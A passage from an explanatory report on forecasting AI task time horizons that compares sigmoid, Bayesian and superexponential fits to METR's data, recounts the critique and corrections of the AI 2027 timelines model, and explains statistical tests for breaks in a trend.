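The reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. When fitted to METR's data, the base sigmoid has its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning sigmoid on 6 June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens, unless a new breakthrough starts another S-curve.

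The history of technology has many cases like this. The Astral Codex Ten essay describes the airspeed record as three or four generations of engine, each improving until it reached its limits and the next replaced it. The record then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had a good enough reason to pay for a faster generation. An exponential made of stacked S-curves can end this way if no new S-curve follows.

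The statistical support for the two-part model is weak, however. Ge and colleagues reported a mean squared error of 204 when both parts are sigmoids and 2,875 when both are exponentials, and took this as a sign that sigmoid growth is more plausible. But the version with two exponentials includes METR's simple exponential as a special case, in which $\gamma_2$ is practically zero, and that curve has an error of only 340. The more flexible version could not have an error eight times larger if the models had been fitted to minimise that error. Ge and colleagues instead fitted them to the successes and failures on individual tasks, and calculated the squared error in minutes only afterwards. These errors are therefore poor evidence about the shape of the trend.

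They also proved a theorem about a product of $k$ sigmoids whose inflection points are $\alpha$ apart. Before the first inflection point the product grows like $e^{kx}$, where $x$ is time. Between the first and the last it follows approximately

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(k - \frac{x}{\alpha}\right)^2\right),$$

and after that it flattens. Its growth rate in the middle stretch is $k - x/\alpha$, which drops by one each time another technology passes its inflection point. The theorem therefore predicts a doubling time that lengthens step by step, whereas METR's has shortened since 2023. The fitted model avoids this only because its reasoning term switches on in 2024, which amounts to allowing a break in the trend.

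Ge and colleagues presented their forecast as a plausible alternative to be checked against later data, and said continued exponential growth was also plausible. They were less cautious in their abstract, where they claimed that "the data does not support exponential growth". The later conference version dropped the question from its title and became *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The cautious version of their argument is stronger. They were right that METR's paper did little to rule out other shapes, and their own curve shows how far a reasonable-looking alternative can diverge.

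### Four shapes in one Bayesian model

The statistical problems in these disputes come partly from comparing curves that analysts fitted in different ways. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) avoided this by fitting every shape within one Bayesian model of METR's task results. A Bayesian analysis starts with a probability distribution for each unknown quantity, called the prior, and updates it with the data to get the posterior.

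Moss gave each AI model an ability and each task a difficulty. A task's difficulty depends on the logarithm of the time humans take to do it, plus a random amount for each task, because tasks of equal length are not equally hard. Moss estimated that a task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length is as difficult for AI models as a typical task that takes humans 4.7 times longer.

Moss modelled ability as a trend over time and, varying only the trend's shape, compared a linear trend, which corresponds to exponential growth in horizons, with a quadratic, a power law that can bend either way, and a saturating S-curve. The S-curve has a ceiling on ability, which is roughly the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues put their ceiling on the horizon itself, in minutes. Moss's data covered METR's newer task suite up to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

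The four versions fitted almost equally well. All had a Brier score of 0.067, and their scores for predicting left-out results differed by about six points at most. The measure, called ELPD-LOO, adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that a model would assign to each result if that result were missing from the data. The forecasts were very different:

| Trend in ability | One-month horizon, mean (95% interval) | 125-year horizon, mean (95% interval) |
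| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

Moss included the 125-year horizon because the AI Futures forecasters had used it as a marker for an AI that could fully automate coding. Going from one month to 125 years takes about ten and a half doublings. The linear trend, at 4.3 months per doubling, covers them in nearly four years, while the quadratic takes just over two. The gap between their forecasts therefore grows from 10 months at the one-month threshold to 31 months at the 125-year threshold. Each interval covers only the uncertainty within one curve shape, so anyone who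 reads only the linear row will be far too confident.

The equal scores are weak evidence about the trend if each left-out item is one AI model's result on one task, as is usual. Moss allowed each model's ability to be above or below the curve, so a model's results on the other tasks largely determine its estimated ability, whichever curve is fitted. Leaving out whole models, especially the newest, would be a harder test. Epoch AI did something similar when it ranked eight candidate curves by how well they predicted data outside the fit.

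Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. The posterior for that date hardly moved from the prior, so the data contained practically no information about it. A singularity date estimated from this curve therefore mostly reflects the modeler's own assumption. The priors matter for the other curves too, which is a weakness because Moss left the choice of priors to AI coding tools, judged the results reasonable, and did not test how different priors changed the forecasts. He also treated the human times as exact, which makes all the intervals too narrow.

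Thomas Kwa, a main author on METR's paper, replied that the data go back to 2019 and that some of the shapes would probably not fit the earlier trend. He guessed that the best curves over the full period would be the linear one and a power law that bends slightly upward. The objection is reasonable because Moss's data began with GPT-4 and the slow period that followed, and any smooth curve fitted from there will tend to bend upward. Moss then refitted all four shapes to the combined data. The differences in predictive score shrank to about three points at most, so the early models did not settle which shape fits best. Moss thought the newest models were more useful for forecasting.

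Moss and Kwa also disagreed about horizons at an 80% success rate, but this matters less for forecasts than the choice between a linear and a quadratic trend. Moss claimed that METR overstated these horizons by about a factor of ten, because very hard tasks pull down the average success rate at any given length. Kwa answered that METR's method already included most of this effect, and Moss withdrew his description of the method. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. In Moss's own tables, switching between the two definitions of an 80% horizon moves the 125-year date by 10 months under the quadratic trend and 20 months under the linear one, while switching from the linear to the quadratic trend moves it by about three years.

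The refit to the longer series had a kink that none of the smooth curves followed well. Moss had considered a trend made of two straight segments but skipped it because the computation took too long. Tomas Korenblit fitted one in a follow-up and found a bend in early 2024, where the slope rose from 0.41 to 3.14 units of ability a year. When he combined the two-segment and linear trends into a single forecast, weighted by how well each predicted, the two-segment trend got 64% of the weight. He called this "a lean, not a clear win", since the two fitted almost equally well.

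## The superexponential curve in the AI 2027 forecast

Moss found that METR's data can't distinguish an exponential from its main rivals, so a forecaster who prefers one shape has to defend it on other grounds. The best-known attempt is AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which an AI company has a superhuman coder by March 2027 and superintelligence soon follows. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) describe the simulations they used to argue that 2027 was plausible. They gave almost half the probability to a superexponential curve, in which each doubling takes less time than the last.

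### The model from April 2025

A superhuman coder, in their definition, can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do. On 5% of its computing power, the company can run 30 times as many of these coders as it has research engineers, each working 30 times as fast as its best engineer. The simpler of the two forecasting methods extends METR's trend until horizons are long enough for this. It uses horizons at an 80% success rate and these values, with 80% intervals in brackets:

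| Quantity | Lifland | Jurkovic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Horizon at the start | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Time for the first doubling | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| Chance of exponential growth | 45% | 50% |
| Chance of superexponential growth | 45% | 40% |
| Chance of subexponential growth | 10% | 10% |

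Horizons are measured in working time, at 2,000 hours a year, so a ten-year horizon is 20,000 hours. Each run of the simulation draws a value for every uncertain quantity and calculates a date. Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before in a superexponential run, and 10% more in a subexponential run.

The 4.5 months is a judgement based on METR's seven-month doubling time since 2019, the 3.5 months since 2024 and the 2.5 months on SWE-bench Verified, whose short tasks the annotators had mistimed. Lifland and Jurkovic gave two main reasons for the superexponential curve. The first was the recent speed-up, which they admitted rested on few data points. The second was that, for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day tasks. They weren't sure that this applies to AI models, which so far had relied more on knowledge than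 on general reasoning.

In every run, AI models also speed up the research that produces their successors, so even the runs with "exponential" growth grow faster than exponentially over calendar time.

With this method, Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder was August 2027. He put more weight on the other method, which estimates when AI models will match the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks, and then adds time for obstacles such as very large codebases. Its median was December 2028. The curve's shape matters less there because extending the time horizon takes up only about 18 of the 42 added months. Lifland's overall median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028.

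### Infinitely many doublings in 45 months

If the first doubling takes $D$ months and each later one takes $r$ times as long as the one before, then $n$ doublings take

$$D\,(1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{n-1}) = D\,\frac{1 - r^n}{1 - r}.$$

With $r = 0.9$, the term $r^n$ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches $10D$. For $D = 4.5$ that is 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in January 2029. An exponential with the same first doubling time completes ten doublings by then.

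Writing $\alpha$ for the 10% reduction and solving for the horizon $h$ at time $t$ gives

$$h = h_0\left(1 - \frac{\alpha t}{D}\right)^{\log 2/\log(1-\alpha)},$$

where $h_0$ is the starting horizon. This is the hyperbola from the shapes above, with an exponent $q$ of about 6.6. The next table shows how long it takes from April 2025 to reach each forecaster's threshold, leaving out AI's speed-up of research and the time needed to make the coder cheap.

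| Reduction per doubling | 1.5-month horizon | 10-year horizon | Infinite horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (exponential) | 45 months | 73 months | never |
| 5% | 36 months | 51 months | 90 months (October 2032) |
| 10% | 29 months | 37 months | 45 months (January 2029) |
| 15% | 24 months | 28 months | 30 months (October 2027) |

Halving the reduction to 5% delays the infinite horizon by almost four years. The original simulations nevertheless used exactly 10% in every superexponential run.

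The curve also reduces the effect of a large disagreement between the two forecasters. Lifland's threshold is about 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, which makes a difference of more than two years with exponential growth but eight months with the 10% rule.

### The starting horizon

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the code and objected to the curve itself in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. The horizon becomes infinite after a time $D/\alpha$, whatever the starting horizon. A Reddit user had already rerun the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, though the median moved to 2035.

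Lowering the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds adds about 36 doublings. That delays the ten-year horizon by more than 13 years under the exponential, but by only eight months under the 10% rule.

In the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, from late 2025, Lifland and his colleagues answered that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. In their view, how easy a doubling is depends on how capable AI models are, so the doubling that starts at 15 minutes should take 4.5 months wherever the curve begins. Under that rule, a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would take 16 years to double for the first time and about 160 years to reach 15 minutes.

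This is a good answer to the nanosecond test, which combined a tiny horizon with a doubling time measured on far more capable models. But the forecast still depends on two numbers, $D$ and $\alpha$. An error in $D$ causes a proportional error in the time to an infinite horizon, and $D$ depends heavily on where an analyst starts the fit.

### Running the model backwards

titotal also ran the simulation backwards from 2025 to see whether it reproduced the past. In the code, AI multiplied the speed of algorithmic progress by a factor that grew from about 1.1 in 2025 to 8.5, Lifland's median, when the superhuman coder arrives. If $x$ is the share of the way covered, the factor was

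$$1.1 \times \left(\frac{8.5}{1.1}\right)^{x}.$$

Before 2025, $x$ is negative and the factor falls below 1, which implies that AI tools slowed research down. For 2022, titotal calculated an overall research speed of around 0.6, although Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress 3 to 30% faster in 2022 to 2024. The superexponential curve with this speed-up included also fit METR's past horizons badly.

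AI Futures Project conceded the point and traced it to a bug. Lifland had meant to interpolate the gain above 1:

$$1 + 0.1 \times \left(\frac{7.5}{0.1}\right)^{x}.$$

Halfway to the superhuman coder, the correction gives a factor of 1.87 instead of 3.06, and the factor never falls below 1. This change alone moved the median forecast nine months later. It also made the superexponential curve fit past horizons much better and the exponential curve fit them worse. The forecasters called the good fit partly luck, since they hadn't tested it before publication.

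AI Futures and titotal disagreed about how much a match to past data should count. AI Futures gave little weight to models before GPT-3.5 and said that the trend could change anyway. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, a commentary on the exchange, partly sided with AI Futures and judged that titotal's demand for a close match went too far in several places. Running the curve backward is still worth doing, because it exposed a nine-month error.

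Even a good fit to past data couldn't have established the curve. titotal fitted a curve of the same form to METR's data, letting the reduction in doubling time vary instead of fixing it at 10%, and got 8.4% per doubling. Another upward-bending curve with three parameters fitted about equally well. By 2030, the first curve reaches an infinite time horizon, while the second reaches a few months.

### The graph on the website

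The AI 2027 website showed METR's data with a curve rising steeply into 2027. According to its caption, each doubling gets 15% easier, but the simulations used 10%. titotal found that no run of the model had produced the curve. The graph also placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, which would have made the fit look worse. Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, had shared versions of the graph as support for the forecast when new AI models came out, though Kokotajlo added that it was far too early to call.

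The AI Futures Project accepted that it should have plotted an actual model run or labelled the curve clearly. While preparing its reply, it found another bug. The code had applied the 15% to doublings of the horizon's logarithm instead of doublings of the horizon, and the logarithm doubles only a few times between eight seconds and several years. The corrected curve rises less steeply in 2025 and lies closer to the model's runs.

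The forecasters argued that the mistake had made their case look weaker than it was. The published curve was higher in 2025 than the forecasting model's central run, so new AI models that matched the curve were ahead of what the forecasting model implied. This argument holds for the speed of growth, but, as the forecasters acknowledged, the new results gave little evidence about whether growth was superexponential.

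### The argument from unlimited horizons

The AI Futures Project conceded that it had underdeveloped its case for the superexponential curve, but concluded that it should have given the curve more than 45% weight. Its main reason was Kwa and colleagues' argument that an AI able to do every task people can do would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches.

The argument depends on defining a task's length as the time people need for it. If length meant something like the number of steps, there could always be tasks too long for any given AI. When length is measured in human time, an AI that matches people at every length has no such limit.

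Lifland and Jurkovic had doubted this in a footnote to the original forecast. METR measures how often AI models succeed, not whether they beat people, and people's success rate also falls as tasks get longer. If an AI's success rate keeps falling, it may drop below 80% at some very long but finite length. The later reply considered this possible but thought it more likely that the success rate would rise with length or settle above 80%, because AI models would get more time and computing power on longer tasks. But METR's logistic curve falls to zero whenever it falls at all, so the fitted horizon is infinite only if success doesn't decline with length.

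Lifland supported his view by imagining a human coder sped up 100 times, with time for 100 attempts at each task. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the coder can recognise a success, the chance of completing the task is $1 - (1-p)^{100}$, which exceeds 80% once $p$ passes 1.6%. This assumes the attempts are independent. A coder who fails for lack of an idea will often fail again for the same reason, so the true chance could be much lower.

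titotal questioned what would drive such growth near the end. With median values, the horizon goes from 1,000 working years to 10,000 in about five weeks. Computing power, data and staff hardly change in that time, and the model counts AI's help with research separately. The forecasters' answer is that very long tasks all draw on the same skills, such as planning, splitting up work and correcting mistakes, so an AI that can do the first kind needs little more for the second. This is plausible, but METR's tasks are far too short to test it.

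Even if the argument is right, the curve could bend late. Suppose horizons double every 4.5 months until they reach one month, after which the doubling time starts to shrink by 30% with each doubling. Growth is exactly exponential for the first 42 months, and the horizon becomes infinite 15 months later.

Lifland's intuition was also that the curve would bend late, with the bend becoming substantial at horizons of weeks to months. When he estimated the difficulty of doublings without looking at what this implied for the curve, he had difficulty falling 7% per doubling between hours and weeks and 30% between weeks and years. By these estimates, a constant 10% reduction is too large at first and too small later, but he found no equally simple function that did better.

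### Corrections and later versions

In a May 2025 update, made public in June, Lifland let the superexponential phase start later. A quarter of the runs were superexponential from the beginning, and in most of the others the phase could begin as horizons lengthened. titotal thought this odd, since a recent speed-up can't justify a superexponential phase that hasn't started yet. Lifland answered that the theoretical case is stronger at longer horizons, and that case does support a delayed start better than an immediate one. The change moved his median by five months, while better modelling of diminishing returns in research moved it by 13.

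The forecasters also withdrew an argument that shorter delays between training and release favour a superexponential trend. titotal had pointed out that if the delays used to be longer, correcting for them makes recent progress look slower. The forecasters agreed that the RE-Bench step served little purpose and dropped it from the next model. AI Futures Project reported that the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, together moved Lifland's median in the simpler method from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

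In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both methods with one. It forecasts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the AI 2027 models did, largely because it assumes that AI will speed up research less before that point. The forecast moved later even though the group now favoured the superexponential shape more strongly. In August 2026 Lifland answered questions about the curve on AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast episode on AI 2027 that included a segment on when time horizons go infinite.

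The new model measures progress in effective compute, the computing power that developers would need to train an equally capable AI using the methods of a fixed year. It replaces the 10% reduction with a "doubling difficulty growth factor" $d$, the ratio of the progress needed for each doubling of the horizon to the progress needed for the previous one. A value of 1 means exponential growth, and the median setting is 0.92. When $d$ is below 1, the horizon becomes infinite after $1/(1-d)$ times the progress needed for the first doubling, which is 12.5 times for $d = 0.92$, compared with 10 times for 0.90 and 50 times for 0.98.

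Kwa, writing on METR's site, called the unlimited-horizon argument a good one for eventual superexponential growth. But he noted that there is little data on how strong the effect will be, and that changing $d$ alone can move the first AI that fully automates coding from 2028 to 2050. METR's measurements can barely constrain $d$. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, a horizon that starts at 15 minutes reaches four hours after 15.5 months if $d$ is 0.90 and after 16.7 months if it is 0.95. A typical error in a single horizon has a much larger effect than this 1.2-month gap, yet the two curves reach infinity 45 months apart.

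## Statistical tests for a break in a trend

Superexponential curves speed up a little with every doubling. A straight line that breaks at some date is a simpler way to describe a change of pace, and Korenblit fitted a two-segment trend of this kind to METR's results. A line with a break always fits at least as closely as a line without one, so a better fit alone doesn't show that the trend changed. Since 1960, statisticians have developed several methods for deciding how much better the fit must be to count as evidence of a break. The required improvement depends heavily on whether the analyst fixed the date in advance or searched the data for it.

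### Jumps and kinks

A break can change the level of a trend, its slope, or both:

$$y = a + b\,t + j\cdot 1_{t>\tau} + c\,(t-\tau)_+$$

In this formula, $y$ is a model's score (for METR, the logarithm of its time horizon), $t$ is its release date and $\tau$ is the date of the break. The term $1_{t>\tau}$ is 0 up to the break and 1 afterwards, so $j$ is the size of a jump. The term $(t-\tau)_+$ is 0 until the break and then equals the time since the break, so $c$ is the change of slope at a kink. *Testing for Breaks in Trends with an Application to Fertility* (Doornik, 2022) treats a jump alone, a kink alone and the two together as separate models. With both terms, the formula describes two unconnected lines.

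Jumps and kinks lead to different forecasts. If horizons double every seven months, a jump of two doublings makes every later milestone arrive 14 months earlier. A kink that shortens the doubling time from seven months to four makes a milestone ten doublings away arrive 30 months earlier, and one twenty doublings away 60 months earlier.

### A date fixed in advance

The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test for a break at a known date in 1960. It has three steps:

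1. Fit one line to all $n$ models and add up the squared errors, $S_0$.
2. Fit separate lines to the models before and after the date and add up their squared errors, $S_1$.
3. Calculate

$$F = \frac{(S_0 - S_1)/2}{S_1/(n-4)}.$$

The two lines have two more coefficients than the single line, so the numerator is the reduction in squared error per extra coefficient. The denominator estimates the variance of the errors. If the true trend is one straight line and the errors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the distribution of $F$ is known exactly, even for a short series.

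Suppose the total squared error for 14 AI models is 2.0 around one line and 1.0 around two separate lines. Then $F = (1.0/2)/(1.0/10) = 5.0$. This exceeds the 5% critical value of 4.10, so the Chow test indicates a break. If the trend were straight, $F$ would be 5.0 or more about 3.1% of the time.

That percentage is right only if the analyst chose the date without looking at the scores, which is hard to do for a famous date. Economists had this problem with the oil shock of 1974, which was the obvious date to test for a slowdown in output mainly because output had slowed after it. September 2024, when OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, raises a similar problem for AI. An analyst might as reasonably have tested the release of GPT-4 or of the first models trained to use tools, and September 2024 stands out partly because scores rose quickly afterwards.

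### A date found by searching

Also in 1960, Richard Quandt proposed calculating $F$ for every possible date and taking the largest value. Economists made little use of the idea for three decades because nobody knew how large the largest value would be if there were no break. Donald Andrews worked out the answer in 1993, and the result is the Quandt–Andrews or sup-F test:

$$\sup F = \max_{\tau_1 \le \tau \le \tau_2} F(\tau).$$

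Analysts leave out break dates near either end of the series, where one of the two lines would rest on very few points. In the lecture slides *Structural Breaks*, Hansen (2012) recommends excluding the first and last 15% of the series. With 14 models, this leaves ten candidate dates, from just after the second model to just after the eleventh.

The largest of ten $F$ values will often exceed 4.10 by chance, so the critical value has to be higher. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews 2003), which corrects the original tables, gives 11.72 for two coefficients at the 5% level with 15% trimming. The tables use the Wald statistic, which is $F$ times the number of coefficients tested, so the critical value for $F$ is 5.86. The example's $F$ of 5.0 is below that and exactly at Andrews's 10% critical value.

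Andrews's critical value of 5.86 is too low for a trend line. Andrews assumed that the explanatory variables behave the same way throughout the series, but release dates only increase. *Testing for Multiple Structural Changes with Non-Homogeneous Regressors* (Kurozumi, 2014) recalculated the critical values for a regression on a constant and a linear trend. The 5% value is 12.80, or 6.40 in units of $F$. By these values, the test on the 14 models isn't significant even at the 10% level, which requires 5.54.

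The critical values in both tables assume a very long series, but the example has only 14 models. Its Wald statistic is 10 if the analyst estimates the variance by dividing the squared error by $n-4$, and 14 if the analyst divides by $n$, as Kurozumi's formula does. The two versions agree in a long series, but here 14 exceeds both tabulated values and 10 exceeds neither. Chow's test has the same problem if an analyst uses its long-series critical value of 3.00 instead of the exact 4.10.

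A crude correction that works for a series of any length is to multiply the p-value by the number of dates tried. With ten dates, a p-value of 3.1% becomes at most 31%, and the critical value for $F$ rises to 9.43. This correction is too strict because neighbouring dates give nearly the same lines, so their $F$ values rise and fall together. The right critical value for the example is therefore between 4.10 and 9.43.

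Simulation can narrow that range. Hansen recommends a bootstrap that keeps the dates unchanged, replaces the scores with random noise of the same size as the fitted errors, and repeats the whole search at least 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of simulated series whose largest statistic exceeds the real one. Hansen's example is a regression with seven coefficients, fitted to about 200 quarterly observations of US economic growth from 1960 to 2011. The tables gave a p-value of 0.008 and the bootstrap gave 0.106. Kurozumi's simulations were more favorable to the tables, with false alarms in 4.1% of series when 120 observations followed a simple trend line and the target was 5%. Neither result justifies using a table for 14 models, because both come from much longer series.

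Climate scientists had a long argument about whether warming had slowed around the turn of the century. One group claimed that warming from 2001 to 2014 was significantly slower than from 1972 to 2000. Rahmstorf, Foster and Cahill (2017), in *Global temperature evolution*, simulated 10,000 temperature series with the trend and year-to-year scatter of the earlier period. If that trend had continued, a 14-year period picked at random would have had less than a 2% chance of a trend as low as the one observed in the HadCRUT4 temperature record. But researchers had picked 2001 to 2014 because its trend was low, and 31% of the simulated series contained at least one 14-year period with a trend that low. For NASA's record the share was 73%. Rahmstorf and colleagues also objected that the two trend lines did not meet, so the fit included a jump that the simple comparison of slopes ignored. A Chow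 test, which accounts for the jump, gave a p-value of 0.0635 for HadCRUT4 and 0.295 for the NOAA record, without correcting for the choice of dates. When they required the lines to meet in 2001, none of the five records they examined showed a change of slope at even 80% confidence.

Analysts of AI trends usually notice a bend before they test for one. Searching all the dates is then appropriate even if they test only one, because they chose that date by looking at the data.

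### How well the data date a break

The usual estimate of when the break happened is the date with the largest $F$, which is also the date at which two lines leave the smallest squared error. This estimate can be very imprecise. For Hansen's growth regression, the best date was the last quarter of 1980, but many other dates fitted almost as well. A standard method by Jushan Bai gave a 90% interval from 1979 to 1982. A method by Graham Elliott and Ulrich Müller, designed for small and moderate breaks, gave an interval from 1981 to 2011, more than half of the series.

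Bai's formula gives a rough idea of how precisely a break can be dated with AI data. If the lines before and after the break are typically one standard deviation of noise apart, the 90% interval extends 7.7 observations on either side of the estimated date, which covers all of a 14-model series. If they are two standard deviations apart, it extends about two models either way. An analyst can therefore be fairly sure that a large break exists without being able to say which company's release caused it.

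After dating a break, a forecaster must also decide which models to use. Hansen says there is no good theory of forecasting after a break. Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann showed that the best sample includes everything after the break and some observations from before it, because the extra data reduce random error while adding only a little bias. In their simulations, elaborate ways of choosing how much earlier data to include brought little gain, so Hansen advises simply splitting the series at the estimated date. With AI data, that can leave five or six models for the forecast.

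### Several breaks

Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the searched-date test to several breaks in 1998. Their procedure tests for one break against none, then two against one, and so on until an additional break is not significant. For each number of breaks, it chooses the combination of dates with the smallest total squared error. Checking every combination soon becomes slow, so they also published an algorithm whose computation grows only with the square of the length of the series.

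Doornik found that the original theory behind this procedure excludes explanatory variables that trend over time. The algorithm also doesn't work for a kink without a jump, because it fits lines that share a value at the start of the series instead of meeting at the break. Doornik's replacement moves one break at a time to a better date until no move helps.

Getting the number of breaks right also matters more for kinks than for jumps. If an analyst looks for one break in a series with two jumps, the search tends to find one of the two real dates, but with two kinks the estimated date need not be near either. For example, if AI progress slowed in 2023 and sped up in 2024, a search for a single kink could pick a date when nothing changed.

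Short series can't support many breaks. A model with two breaks and three unconnected lines has eight parameters (six coefficients and two break dates) for 14 points. It would beat a single line on the small-sample criterion described below only if it cut the squared error from 2.0 to less than 0.12.

### Lines that meet

A jump in the trend is often implausible. In that case the natural model is a hinge, in which two segments meet at the break ($j = 0$ in the formula above). If the break date is fixed in advance, this is an ordinary regression with one extra coefficient. Estimating the date is harder, because the squared error doesn't change smoothly as the hinge moves past a data point.

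Vito Muggeo's method, from 2003, starts with a guess $\tau_0$ and fits a line, a hinge at $\tau_0$ and a small jump at $\tau_0$. If the guess is wrong, the two segments don't quite meet, and the size of the gap shows how far to move the hinge:

$$\tau_1 = \tau_0 + \frac{\gamma}{c},$$

where $c$ is the fitted change of slope and $\gamma$ is the fitted coefficient on minus the jump term $1_{t>\tau_0}$. The analyst repeats the step from the new date until the gap closes. Muggeo's R package *segmented* automates this, and Epoch AI used it for one of its eight candidate curves. The method can settle on a date that is only the best in its neighbourhood, so it needs several starting guesses.

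To test whether the hinge is real, analysts often use a result that R. B. Davies published in 1987. The break date has no meaning if the trend doesn't break, which is why ordinary tests fail when the analyst has estimated it. Davies found an upper bound for the p-value. The analyst calculates the usual test statistic for the change of slope at a series of fixed dates. If $M$ is the largest value and $V$ is the sum of the absolute changes from each date to the next, then the one-sided p-value is at most

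$$\Phi(-M) + \frac{V e^{-M^2/2}}{\sqrt{8\pi}},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fraction is the price of searching, and it grows when the statistic moves up and down a lot between dates.

Suppose the best hinge for the 14 models leaves a squared error of 1.2. The test statistic at that date is 2.7, and for a date fixed in advance the normal distribution gives a two-sided p-value of 0.7%. If the statistic rises from 1 to 2.7 and falls back to 1 across the candidate dates, $V$ is 3.4 and the bound is 4.2%, six times as large. With only 14 models this bound is still too low, because the normal distribution does not account for the uncertainty in the noise estimate. The exact p-value for the fixed date, which does, is 2% rather than 0.7%.

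### BIC and small-sample AIC

Information criteria compare any number of models at once and don't need a critical value. Each adds a penalty for parameters to a measure of misfit, and the model with the lowest total wins. For errors with constant variance, the Bayesian information criterion, which Gideon Schwarz proposed in 1978, is

$$\text{BIC} = n\ln\frac{S}{n} + k\ln n,$$

where $S$ is the model's squared error and $k$ its number of parameters. The small-sample version of Akaike's information criterion is

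$$\text{AICc} = n\ln\frac{S}{n} + 2k + \frac{2k(k+1)}{n-k-1}.$$

The last term is negligible in long series but grows quickly as the number of parameters approaches the number of data points. Since the analyst estimated the break date, it counts as a parameter:

| Model | Squared error | Parameters | BIC | AICc |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One line | 2.0 | 2 | −22.0 | −22.2 |
| Line with a hinge | 1.2 | 4 | −23.8 | −21.9 |
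| Two separate lines | 1.0 | 5 | −23.8 | −19.4 |

Two separate lines score 1.8 points better than one line on BIC but 2.7 points worse on AICc. Some analysts also count the error variance as a parameter, which leaves the BIC gap unchanged but widens the AICc gap to almost 6 points.

For one line against two, each method amounts to a minimum value of $F$, so the methods are easy to compare:

| Method | $F$ needed for a break | Verdict on $F = 5.0$ |
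| --- | --- | --- |
| BIC, break date counted | 3.80 | break |
| Chow test, date fixed in advance | 4.10 | break |
| Sup-F, Andrews's table | 5.86 | no break |
| Sup-F, Kurozumi's table for trends | 6.40 | no break |
| AICc, break date counted | 7.13 | no break |
| Ten Chow tests, p-value multiplied by ten | 9.43 | no break |

With 14 models, BIC requires a smaller $F$ to accept a break than a Chow test with a date fixed in advance, even though the date came from a search. If the analyst forgets to count the date as a parameter, the required $F$ drops to 2.29. If the date counts as two parameters, the single line has the lower BIC. BIC's reputation for favouring simple models comes from large datasets, where $\ln n$ is large, but $\ln 14$ is only 2.64. If the true trend were straight, BIC would probably still favour two lines well over 10% of the time.

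AICc is the safer of the two criteria for a series this short, but it will miss many real breaks. If AICc selects a single line, that alone doesn't show that the pace was constant.

### Bayesian comparison and online detection

To account for the search over break dates, a Bayesian analysis gives each candidate date a prior probability, calculates how well a break at that date predicts the data, and averages the results using the priors as weights. If a break fits well at one of ten dates and badly at the other nine, the evidence for a break is much weaker than the best fit alone suggests. *A Review of Changepoint Detection Models* (2019) traces this approach to work by Barry and Hartigan in 1993.

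BIC is a quick approximation to this calculation. In the example, the data are $2^7 = 128$ times as probable under the two best-fitting lines as under the best single line. The penalty for three extra parameters divides this by $14^{3/2}$, or about 52, which leaves a factor of 2.4 in favour of the break. A prior probability of 50% for a break then becomes 71%, and a prior of 20% becomes 38%. Raising the prior from 20% to 50% multiplies the odds of a break by 4, so the choice between these priors matters more than the data.

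All these methods look back at a finished series. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, designed an algorithm that updates its estimate as each observation arrives. It keeps track of the run length, which is the number of observations since the last break. At every step the run either grows by one or drops to zero:

$$P(r_t = r+1) \propto P(r_{t-1}=r)\,\pi_r(y_t)\,(1-H)$$

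$$P(r_t = 0) \propto H\sum_r P(r_{t-1}=r)\,\pi_r(y_t)$$

Here $H$ is the prior chance of a break at each step, and $\pi_r(y_t)$ is the probability density that a trend fitted to the last $r$ models assigns to the new score. A possible break becomes more probable if its new trend predicts the following scores well, and less probable if it doesn't.

Suppose $H$ is 10% and the existing trend predicts the next model's horizon with a standard deviation of half a doubling. A trend that has just begun gives a less precise prediction, centred on the same value but with a standard deviation of two doublings. If the model comes out one doubling above the old line, the probability that a new trend began just before it rises from 10% to 15%. If it comes out one and a half doublings above, the probability rises to 65%, but with $H$ at 2% it would be only 26%. An analyst who expects a break every ten models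 and one who expects a break every fifty will therefore disagree about whether the same release marks a new trend.

One odd score can also look like the start of a new trend. *Monitoring Deforestation Using Multivariate Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Outliers* (2021) therefore extends the algorithm to allow for outliers. For AI models, the simplest way to guard against this is to wait for two or three more releases.

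### What AI data do to the tests

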